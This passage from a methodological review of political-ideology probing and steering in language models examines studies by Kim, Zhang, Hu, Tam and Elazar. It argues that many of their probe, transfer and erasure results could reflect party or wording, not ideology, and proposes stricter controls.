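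An appendix summarises the readings for 90 essays per model, all written without instructions to take a side. Mistral's readings had a standard deviation of 0.649, compared with 0.349 for Llama and 0.356 for Vicuna. Kim and colleagues interpret the larger figure as a greater diversity of perspectives. But the scores of members of Congress have a standard deviation of only about 0.47, assuming the parties are equal in size and have Pew's averages and a standard deviation of 0.15 each. It seems unlikely that the words of ordinary essays differ more in ideology than members of Congress do. Much of the variation probably comes from other properties of the words, such as their grammatical role.

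To score the colouring, a researcher could have people label each sentence as left, right or neither without seeing the colours, then calculate the AUC within each topic and compare it with a word-count baseline.

### From names to pictures

In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a University of Chicago thesis, Zhang (2026) applied a text-trained direction to images. The model, Qwen3-VL, splits a picture into small patches and converts them into tokens that pass through the same layers as words. Zhang trained probes on lawmakers' names as before, asked the model to describe a picture in one sentence, and averaged the probes' readings over all the image tokens.

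On 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress, the average reading correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. On 1,367 images that members of Congress had posted on Twitter, including rallies, graphics and memes, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging by member. On 25,000 generic photographs, the direction linked dense cities, Pride symbols and public transport with liberals, and cattle, cowboys and gas stations with conservatives. Zhang treats this last test as exploratory because the photographs have no labels.

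Zhang concedes that DW-NOMINATE is closely tied to party and that the probes start from politicians' names. But the probes' direction also works on pictures, and adding it to a model's activations changes how the model judges political statements. Zhang argues that such broad transfer makes the entanglement informative, and that the models have learned "a single, shared representational dimension" that combines a politician's identity, party and ideology with the look of political images.

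A direction for party alone would transfer in the same way. Models learn from text and captions that link Republicans with ranches and Democrats with cities, so a party direction should respond to cowboys too. The correlations are also well within reach of a party detector. Party membership has a correlation of about 0.94 with DW-NOMINATE. If a detector guesses the party correctly with probability $a$, and the parties are equal in size, the correlation between its guesses and the scores is

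$$r = 0.94\,(2a - 1)$$

An accuracy of 79% gives 0.54, and 81% gives 0.58. Neither figure requires any information about differences within a party.

The portrait test also has the identity problem. Most of the portraits show people whose names Zhang used to train the probes, so a model that recognises Elizabeth Warren's face could retrieve what it associates with her name. Zhang accepts that recognition may play a part. If the model doesn't recognise a face, it could still infer the party from gender or ethnicity. The largest difference between the parties' portraits was near eye level, which fits both explanations. Portraits of obscure state legislators, matched on age, gender and ethnicity, would be a better test.

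Zhang's claim that party and ideology share one dimension could be true, but transfer across the whole Congress can't establish it, because party and ideology vary together there. Zhang suggests training a probe on party manifestos and testing whether it identifies politicians' parties from their names or portraits. A positive result would show that the direction isn't a by-product of recognising politicians. However, each manifesto belongs to a party, so a direction that encodes only party would also produce a positive result.

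Training a probe only on Democrats would be more informative. The probe couldn't learn to predict scores from party, since all its training examples would be Democrats, and region is only weakly related to Democrats' scores. If the probe then placed Republicans to the right of moderate Democrats, the order within one party and the division between the parties would share a direction. If it scattered Republicans across the scale, party and ideology might have separate directions, or the probe might be too noisy, since it would have fewer than 300 training examples and a narrow range of scores.

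### One axis or several?

A single left-right direction can also fail by mixing up different kinds of issues. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, replaced it with four dimensions. Each has a left and a right end:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
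| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

One study used GPT-4o to write about 10,000 statements on 970 news headlines, from both ends of the relevant dimension. It then extracted a direction for each end of each dimension from eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of its methods takes the direction along which the activations of paired left and right statements differ most.

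With this method, the directions for economic equality and civil authority in Llama 3 8B had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. Equality is on the left and authority on the right, so a single left-right axis would put the similarity near −1. Two unrelated dimensions would put it near 0. The measured value fits neither. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17.

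Hu and colleagues interpret the change as the model gradually separating its representations of two concepts. The early directions may instead have captured something non-political that both sets of statements share, such as a difference in style. The later similarity of −0.17 is more relevant to ideology probes. It suggests that the two dimensions have a little in common but are far from being one axis, although a low similarity between directions is only weak evidence of this.

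They tested whether separate probes transfer better than a single left-right probe. On held-out statements written by GPT-4o, the separate linear probes averaged 92% to 96% accuracy, and the single probe also did well. On statements from outside the dataset, the single probe got worse while the separate probes stayed accurate.

However, the new material was fairly similar to the original. It came from the political quiz 8values, which Hu and colleagues had already used to define their concepts, and from AllSides, where they had collected their headlines. They had also given GPT-4o lists of terms such as "progressive tax" and "deregulation" to define each end of the scale. The probes may therefore have learned vocabulary that the test statements share.

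Their labels don't always match American usage either. Gun policy belongs to the civil dimension, where liberty counts as left, but in Congress defending gun ownership is a conservative position. This may help explain why linear probes were least accurate on the civil dimension in all eight models. These directions and one trained on DW-NOMINATE could therefore classify the same statement about guns differently, even if each is correct by its own standard.

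### Does a stance on one topic carry over to another?

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Jiayi Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between topics by retraining models instead of probing them. They trained models on left- or right-leaning answers about one of six topics (crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science), then measured how the models' answers on the other five changed. For instance, training Llama 3.1 8B on right-leaning answers about crime also moved its answers on other topics to the right.

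To find the source of this spill-over, they compared individual neurons in left-trained and right-trained models. About 4% of neurons differed strongly on every topic, and well under 1% did so only on particular topics. When they copied the values of the first group from a right-trained model into the original model, its answers shifted on all topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic.

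Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training with the general neurons frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average spill-over score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, where 0 would mean no spill-over. When they froze randomly chosen neurons instead, the score was 0.69. They describe the drop of 0.21 as a reduction of about 20%, but it is about a third of the original score. The reduction varied widely by topic, from nearly half for crime to 8% for science.

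Topic alone can't explain this, because if the models stored an unrelated opinion on each issue, training on crime would not change their answers about gender. But party might be the link between topics, since a model trained to sound like a Republican on crime may start to sound like one on everything. The test questions also required the models to write from a "leaning perspective", so they had to take a side, and a model that had just learned right-leaning answers would probably take the right-leaning side.

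The equivalent test for a probe is to train it on five topics and test it on the sixth, repeating this until each topic has been left out once. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.90 on new speeches about the topics in its training data and 0.65 on speeches about the topic left out. Most of its advantage over guessing would then depend on having seen the topic. If the AUC stayed near 0.90, topic words could not explain it, but phrases that a party uses on every topic still could.

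### Prompts with no politics in them

Transfer tests usually check whether a probe responds when it should. Distinctness also requires that it not respond when nothing political is present. *The Neutral Mask* provides some evidence on this. Tam applied the direction trained on congressional tweets to 84 prompts, including unfinished sentences about abortion, the Vietnam War, evolution and the best way to cook a steak. In the chat model, the scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388 and averaged 0.169.

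Nearly all the prompts therefore scored on the Republican side, although the model's answers to the political ones were balanced. The average prompt scored higher than the average tweet by a Republican (0.080). The range includes every prompt, so the one about steak can't have scored clearly Democratic either.

A more plausible explanation is that the zero point doesn't carry over from tweets to prompts. Unfinished sentences differ from tweets in length and format, and either difference could shift all the scores by a similar amount. The ranking of the prompts by score might still be meaningful, but a positive score alone doesn't show that a new text leans right. The same caution applies to the coloured essays, where blue and red depend on a zero point that comes from prompts about lawmakers.

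One steak prompt is too few to show how non-political text scores on the direction. A better control would include hundreds of recipes, repair manuals and sports reports in the same format as the political prompts. If their scores varied about as much as the political ones, the direction would be responding largely to something other than politics. Their average score would also be a better zero point for that format.

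### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction may even change its meaning within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Zhang, Lampinen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a user's instructions can make a probe respond to the situation those instructions set up and not only to outside facts. For example, a probe for true statements might start to rate "the Earth is flat" as true after a user asks the model to play someone who believes it.

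The finding matters for ideology probes because Kim and colleagues trained theirs on a single short prompt but propose using them to monitor a model's political perspective while it writes. After a user has spent twenty messages asking the model to argue like a conservative, a high reading could mean that the text is conservative, or only that the model is processing everything in that role.

Researchers could check whether a probe's scale changes during a conversation by using a few statements whose positions are clear. They would insert the same statements at the beginning, middle and end, and record the probe's readings each time. Suppose a call for lower taxes scores 0.4 at the start and a call for higher taxes scores −0.4. If they later score 0.6 and −0.2, the scale has shifted by 0.2 but still separates the two positions by the same amount. If they score −0.3 and 0.3, their order has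 reversed, so the probe's direction no longer has its original meaning and the readings taken between the two tests are unreliable.

### Which transfer tests exclude which readings

The following tests go roughly from least to most informative. Each assumes that nobody retrains the probe on the new material.

| Test | What success excludes | What could still explain success |
|---|---|---|
| New lawmakers, same prompt | Memorised training examples | Party, identity, voting record |
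| Named outlets or foreign parties | Stored DW-NOMINATE scores | Reputation, associations with party |
| Pictures of unfamiliar people and scenes | Wording, recognition of individuals | Associations with party, demographics |
| Unsigned text on a topic missing from training | Identity, topic words | Phrases a party uses on every topic |
| Members of both parties arguing for the same policy | Party, topic | Wording tied to the position |

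Background checks for gun buyers would suit the last test. The Republican Pat Toomey supported them, while the Democrat Jared Golden voted against extending them. A researcher could collect arguments for and against from members of each party, remove names and party labels, and rewrite everything in plain language so that slogans don't give the speaker away. A hypothetical probe might produce these average readings:

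| | For background checks | Against background checks |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The reading is higher for "against" than for "for" by 0.3 among Democrats and 0.4 among Republicans, an average position effect of 0.35. It is higher for Republicans than for Democrats by 0.6 when the position is "for" and 0.7 when it is "against", an average party effect of 0.65. The probe therefore responds to both, but almost twice as strongly to party. A probe that detected only party would have a position effect of zero, and one that detected only topic would give all four groups the same reading.

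If the probe is supposed to place the speaker, the speaker's party can legitimately have some effect on the reading, because a Republican who supports background checks may still be conservative on most other issues. If it is supposed to place the text, identical arguments should get the same reading whoever makes them. An effect of position on guns alone would show only that the probe detects a stance on guns. To be evidence that the probe measures ideology, the effect would also have to appear for taxes, abortion and immigration, with a probe that was not trained on any of these topics.

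## Steering and erasure as tests of use

A probe could pass all of these transfer tests and still read information the model doesn't use when it writes. For example, a middle layer might compute a senator's party to help predict the "D" or "R" that often follows the name. That information could then remain in the activations without affecting what the model writes about the senator's views. To find out whether the model uses such information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

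### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to an activation $h$ while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The sign of $\alpha$ decides which way the push goes, and its size decides how hard. Erasure, also called ablation, removes whatever varies along the direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a paper about which language a model answers in, uses the formula

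$$h' = h - \left((h-\mu)^\top d\right) d$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $d$ has a length of 1.

In the toy model from the beginning, the activations were (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) for Smith and (0.3, 0.9, 0.6) for Jones, and the probe's direction was (0, 1, 0). Steering Smith's activations with $\alpha = 2$ gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.7), which the probe gives the same score as Jones's. Erasure sets the second number to −0.1 for both, so this probe then gives them the same score.

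If steering changes the output, the direction can influence it, whereas a change after erasure means the model was already relying on something along that direction. Steering can change the output even when erasure does not, because a strong push may affect parts of the model that ordinary text would not.

### Steering essays to the left and right

Kim and colleagues steered with the weights of their lawmaker probes. At each of the best heads, and for every token the model wrote, they replaced the activation $x$ with

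$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ holds the probe's weights and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations. Positive values of $\alpha$ push towards the conservative end.

They asked three models for essays on nine issues, such as abortion, gun control and free speech, and started each essay with "I believe that". They used seven values of $\alpha$ from −30 to 30 and six numbers of heads from 16 to 96, which produced 1,134 essays in total. GPT-4o then rated the ideology of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale. The correlation between $\alpha$ and this rating was 0.607 for Llama, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna.

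These correlations come from the 189 essays per model in the runs that steered 64, 80 or 96 heads, which worked better than steering fewer. With that many essays, correlations between unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so even Vicuna's 0.381 is far larger than chance would produce. Steering in opposite directions also changed the ratings in opposite directions, which damage to the model alone would not explain. Stronger steering, however, made most of the text incoherent.

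To check GPT-4o's ratings, Kim and colleagues had ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rate 21 of the essays. Agreement was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, but all 21 came from Llama, so the check shows only that GPT-4o judges Llama's essays much as people do. We can't tell from it what the people and GPT-4o were responding to, and a party slogan would probably influence both.

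The published examples suggest that slogans contribute to the effect of steering. When steered to the right, Llama wrote that immigration policy should follow freedom and liberty instead of "socialism or globalism". On same-sex marriage, it first wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A rater would recognise the second sentence as conservative, but it contradicts the first.

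Kim and colleagues also tested two events that happened after Llama's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, and supplied the facts in the prompt. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470. With 21 essays per event, the first correlation has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.75. Llama can't have memorised partisan reactions to these events, so the direction must affect something more general. In the published examples, steering changed Llama's arguments for the nuclear law but not its support for it. Llama stressed disadvantaged communities when steered left and energy security when steered right.

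The difference between layers is the best political example of information that a model contains but may not use. Steering only heads in Llama's first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540. Steering only heads in the last 11 layers gave −0.022, although one head in layer 26 predicts DW-NOMINATE with a correlation of 0.840. The late heads may hold information that the model no longer uses. But few of the best heads are in those layers, so the intervention may have been weaker overall, and it had fewer layers left to act through. Repeating the comparison with Vicuna, whose best head is in layer 24, would help distinguish these explanations.

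### Judging bias and choosing a president

Zhang tested whether the same kind of direction affects tasks other than writing opinions. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote 240 one-sentence policy statements in the names of 40 members of Congress. Three steered models then had to say whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. For each number of steered heads, Zhang calculated the correlation between $\alpha$ and the average label:

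| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A negative value means that a model steered to the left labeled more statements conservative. The label coding in the paper would give the opposite signs, but Zhang's description of the Llama 2 results supports this interpretation. Zhang concludes that steering moves the model's own position and that the model rates statements relative to that position. In Llama 3.1, where most of the signs are positive, Zhang thinks ideology and perceived bias share one axis.

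These correlations are imprecise because each is computed from only seven averages, one per value of $\alpha$. A correlation must therefore exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and ten of the 15 do. A correlation of averages also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a tiny but steady change would give a value near 1. The effect was large for Llama 2 with 32 heads, where most labels switched from conservative to liberal between the two extremes of $\alpha$.

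Vocabulary could explain both patterns. American conservatives often use "liberal" as a criticism, so a direction for how Republicans talk might make that word more likely after "The statement is". In Llama 3.1, the conservative end might make the word "conservative" more likely. A researcher could test this by including statements about cooking or the weather. If steering changed those labels just as much, the models would not be judging bias. Reporting how well a steered model still separates liberal statements from conservative ones would also help, since steering can shift the average label without changing that separation.

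For the voting task, Zhang asked the models whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". With the liberal persona, all three models kept choosing Biden no matter how Zhang steered them. With the conservative persona, steering to the right moved Llama 3.1 and Qwen slightly and inconsistently towards Trump, but made Llama 2 more likely to choose Biden.

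Zhang suggests that vote choice may depend on other representations, that the persona may overpower the steering, or that training the models to be agreeable favours Biden. The wording may also matter, because the answer begins "The person would most likely vote for", which makes the task close to a factual question about how liberals vote. Biden is the right answer whatever the model's own leaning, so steering's failure to change the answer is weak evidence that the model does not use the direction.

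*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) found a similar limit outside politics. A direction averaged from examples of a comparison task raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. This may explain why the political essay and voting results differed, since the essay prompts left the position open while the voting prompts named one. Repeating the voting test without a persona, or with one that mentions only a job and a home town, would test this explanation.

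### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 18 along the direction derived from congressional tweets, using 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues. The pushes were 15% to 30% of the activation's length. If that length were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of it, or 1.6%, and the pushes would be about 10 to 19 times as large as that component. The real spread is uneven, but steered activations may well lie outside the range that ordinary text produces.

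Steering reversed some of the model's stances. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the model praised a fairer and more effective system when Tam pushed it to the left and described a nightmare for taxpayers when Tam pushed it to the right. Other published examples match the intended direction less well. The model opposed repealing Obamacare in both conditions. Adding seats to the Supreme Court was mainly a Democratic idea, yet when pushed to the left, the model produced a warning against it from Barack Obama. When pushed to the right, it called the idea a power grab by Trump and then defended it as constitutional. Tam describes the shifts as systematic but reports no counts, so it is unclear how typical these examples are.

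The model also attributed invented statements to real people. In the Medicare example, steering it to the right produced a quotation from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks with a made-up figure for the tax increase. Tam found no source for such quotations and concludes that the direction also encodes who speaks for which side. This is useful for understanding misinformation but awkward as evidence about ideology, because choosing a Republican to quote requires only information about party membership, not about where anyone stands on a scale.

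Tam's prompts without political content partly test whether steering affects everything. Advice on cars and home energy hardly changed, but recommendations on where to live shifted from places like Portland and Seattle to places like Omaha and Tulsa. The effect is therefore somewhat selective, but a list of cities reflects associations with each party's voters more than a political position.

Erasing the direction had uneven results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain biographical description, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative objection, and other completions leaned left. Tam offers three explanations: the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may restore the signal. The published examples don't include the unmodified model's completions, so readers can't tell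 how much erasure reduced the original lean.

### Why erasing one direction is not enough

Tam's own numbers show that the second explanation is at least partly right. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic activation. After a researcher erases a direction $d$, the difference that remains is

$$\delta' = \delta - (d^\top \delta)\,d$$

This is zero only if $d$ and $\delta$ are parallel. For example, if $\delta$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $d$ is (1, 0), the party averages still differ by 0.8 in the second coordinate after the erasure. Parallel directions would separate the parties equally well, but Tam's probe direction separated them far better than the difference of averages did, so the two aren't parallel. Some party information must therefore have remained at layer 18 after the erasure, and a new probe could pick it up.

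Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used a more thorough method on BERT, an early language model that predicts individual words. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, erased its directions, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed equally many random directions. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

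| Property | Probe | Words, before | Words, property erased | Words, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59.3% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT depended on the property. This is strong evidence that a high probe score doesn't show that a model uses the property. The evidence comes from only one layer, however, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT had already used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

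Elazar and colleagues had to remove 264 directions from BERT's representations to erase part-of-speech information, and even erasing whether a word starts a phrase required removing 36. Nobody knows how many directions would have to be removed to erase party or ideology, but one is unlikely to be enough. Removing many directions may also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Performance recovered fully for parts of speech, so the loss of those labels could account for the earlier drop.

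A researcher could adapt this to ideology by erasing differences within a party while keeping the difference between the parties:

$$h' = h - \left((h-\mu_P)^\top d\right) d$$

Here $\mu_P$ is the average activation for the politician's party, so all Democrats get one value along $d$ and all Republicans get another. The model would then write statements for Joe Manchin and Elizabeth Warren. If the statements normally differed in ideology but became more alike after this erasure, the model had been using information beyond party. If nothing changed, the result would again be hard to interpret, because the model might still have stored the difference elsewhere.

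Weak steering is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that a direction built from the average difference between contrasting examples steers more reliably when the individual differences point the same way and the two groups of examples overlap little. A concept that the model represents slightly differently on each issue could therefore affect its output and still be hard to steer with one direction.

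### What a successful push leaves open

Successful steering along one direction doesn't show that a model has a single ideological axis, because many other directions could have the same effect. A direction for conservative slogans, or for topics such as border security, would probably make an essay sound more conservative, just as a party direction might. Hu and colleagues changed models' political leanings using directions for four separate dimensions.

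A direction might also predict ideology and steer the model for different reasons. Quirke cites a 2023 paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who showed that an intervention can change a model's output through a dormant pathway that plays no part in its normal behaviour. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks ideology but later layers don't use it, while the second affects the output but normally stays constant. The direction (1, 1) would predict ideology through the first number and steer through the second. A ridge probe would usually give the second number little weight, so the risk is probably smaller for probes than for directions that researchers choose because they steer well. Even so, decoding and steering together don't prove that the model normally uses the direction.

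Quirke's own experiments show that evidence for a component's role can be incomplete. They test attention heads on simple tasks such as arithmetic and dates, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the same size as most models in political probing. Removing a set of heads in Qwen damaged its calculations with clock times. Probes could decode task information from these heads, and restoring the leading head's original activation repaired 82% of the damage. But moving that head's activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem did not make Qwen add. It raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while an activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.34, so the head evidently carried something broader about the prompt than which operation to perform.

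None of the heads that Quirke tested this way passed every test. The full set of controls covered only about half of the model-task combinations, and Quirke doesn't claim that transferable representations are absent. An equivalent test for ideology would copy an activation from a conservative's statement on taxes into a prompt about abortion, and use one from a liberal's statement on taxes as a control. If both changed the new text equally, the activation would be carrying the topic or format, not the ideology.

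### Comparison directions

The political steering studies need to show that the ideology direction does something that other directions don't. Four comparisons would help most:

- **Random directions of equal size.** Results elsewhere vary. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random directions left a score for a model's use of analogies at about 3.22, while the trained direction raised it to 3.94. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), trained directions scored 65.87 on maths problems in several languages, but random ones of the same length already reached 62.43. Directions from probes trained on shuffled scores would be a harder control, since they come from the same activations and are more likely to affect dimensions that the model uses.
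- **A party direction.** A researcher could train it on sentences that describe invented people as Democrats or Republicans and contain no policy. If it changed the essays as much as the DW-NOMINATE direction did, the steering results would be no evidence for anything beyond party.
- **A topic direction.** This would separate, say, texts about border security from texts about refugees. If it changed the ratings as well, part of the political effect could come from what the essays discuss.
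- **A direction from one party.** If the direction of a probe trained only on Democrats made essays more left-wing or more centrist, this would be better evidence of ideology than any result so far, though it could still reflect members' reputations.

Researchers should apply all the directions to the same heads, using steering vectors of the same length. They also need to compare the directions at equal levels of coherence, because a direction that quickly makes the text incoherent will seem to have little political effect.

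It would also be informative to remove the party direction from the ideology direction and steer with the rest. If $p$ is the party direction with length 1, the rest is

$$d_{\text{rest}} = d - (p^\top d)\,p$$

An effect would suggest that $d$ contains more than $p$. But as with erasure, party may also be encoded in other directions, so $d_{\text{rest}}$ may still contain party information.

### Outcomes that do not depend on tone

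In the essay experiment, GPT-4o judged the writer's ideology and could use any clue in the text. A stricter test would replace the names of parties and politicians, as well as slogans, with neutral wording before raters see the essay, and would have them record which policy it supports. The raters should not know the value of $\alpha$. They should also see essays of similar length, because some models wrote much longer essays about gun control and climate change when Kim and colleagues steered them to the left.

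Outcomes that don't require judging tone would be even better. A steered model could divide a fixed budget between defence and welfare, name a top tax rate, or choose between two plainly worded policies labelled A and B, with the order reversed half the time. If steering to the right lowered the tax rate and raised the defence budget, vocabulary would be a much less likely explanation. Party affiliation would still be a possible explanation, since Republicans also tend to favour lower taxes and more defence spending.

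To separate ideology from party, a researcher could vary which party sponsors a bill and whether the bill cuts or raises spending, then ask the model whether it supports the bill. Steering to the right along an ideology direction should increase support for cuts whichever party proposes them, while steering toward Republicans along a party direction should increase support for Republican bills even when they raise spending. The same test would have to work for abortion, guns and immigration, because a direction for economic policy alone could also change support for spending cuts.
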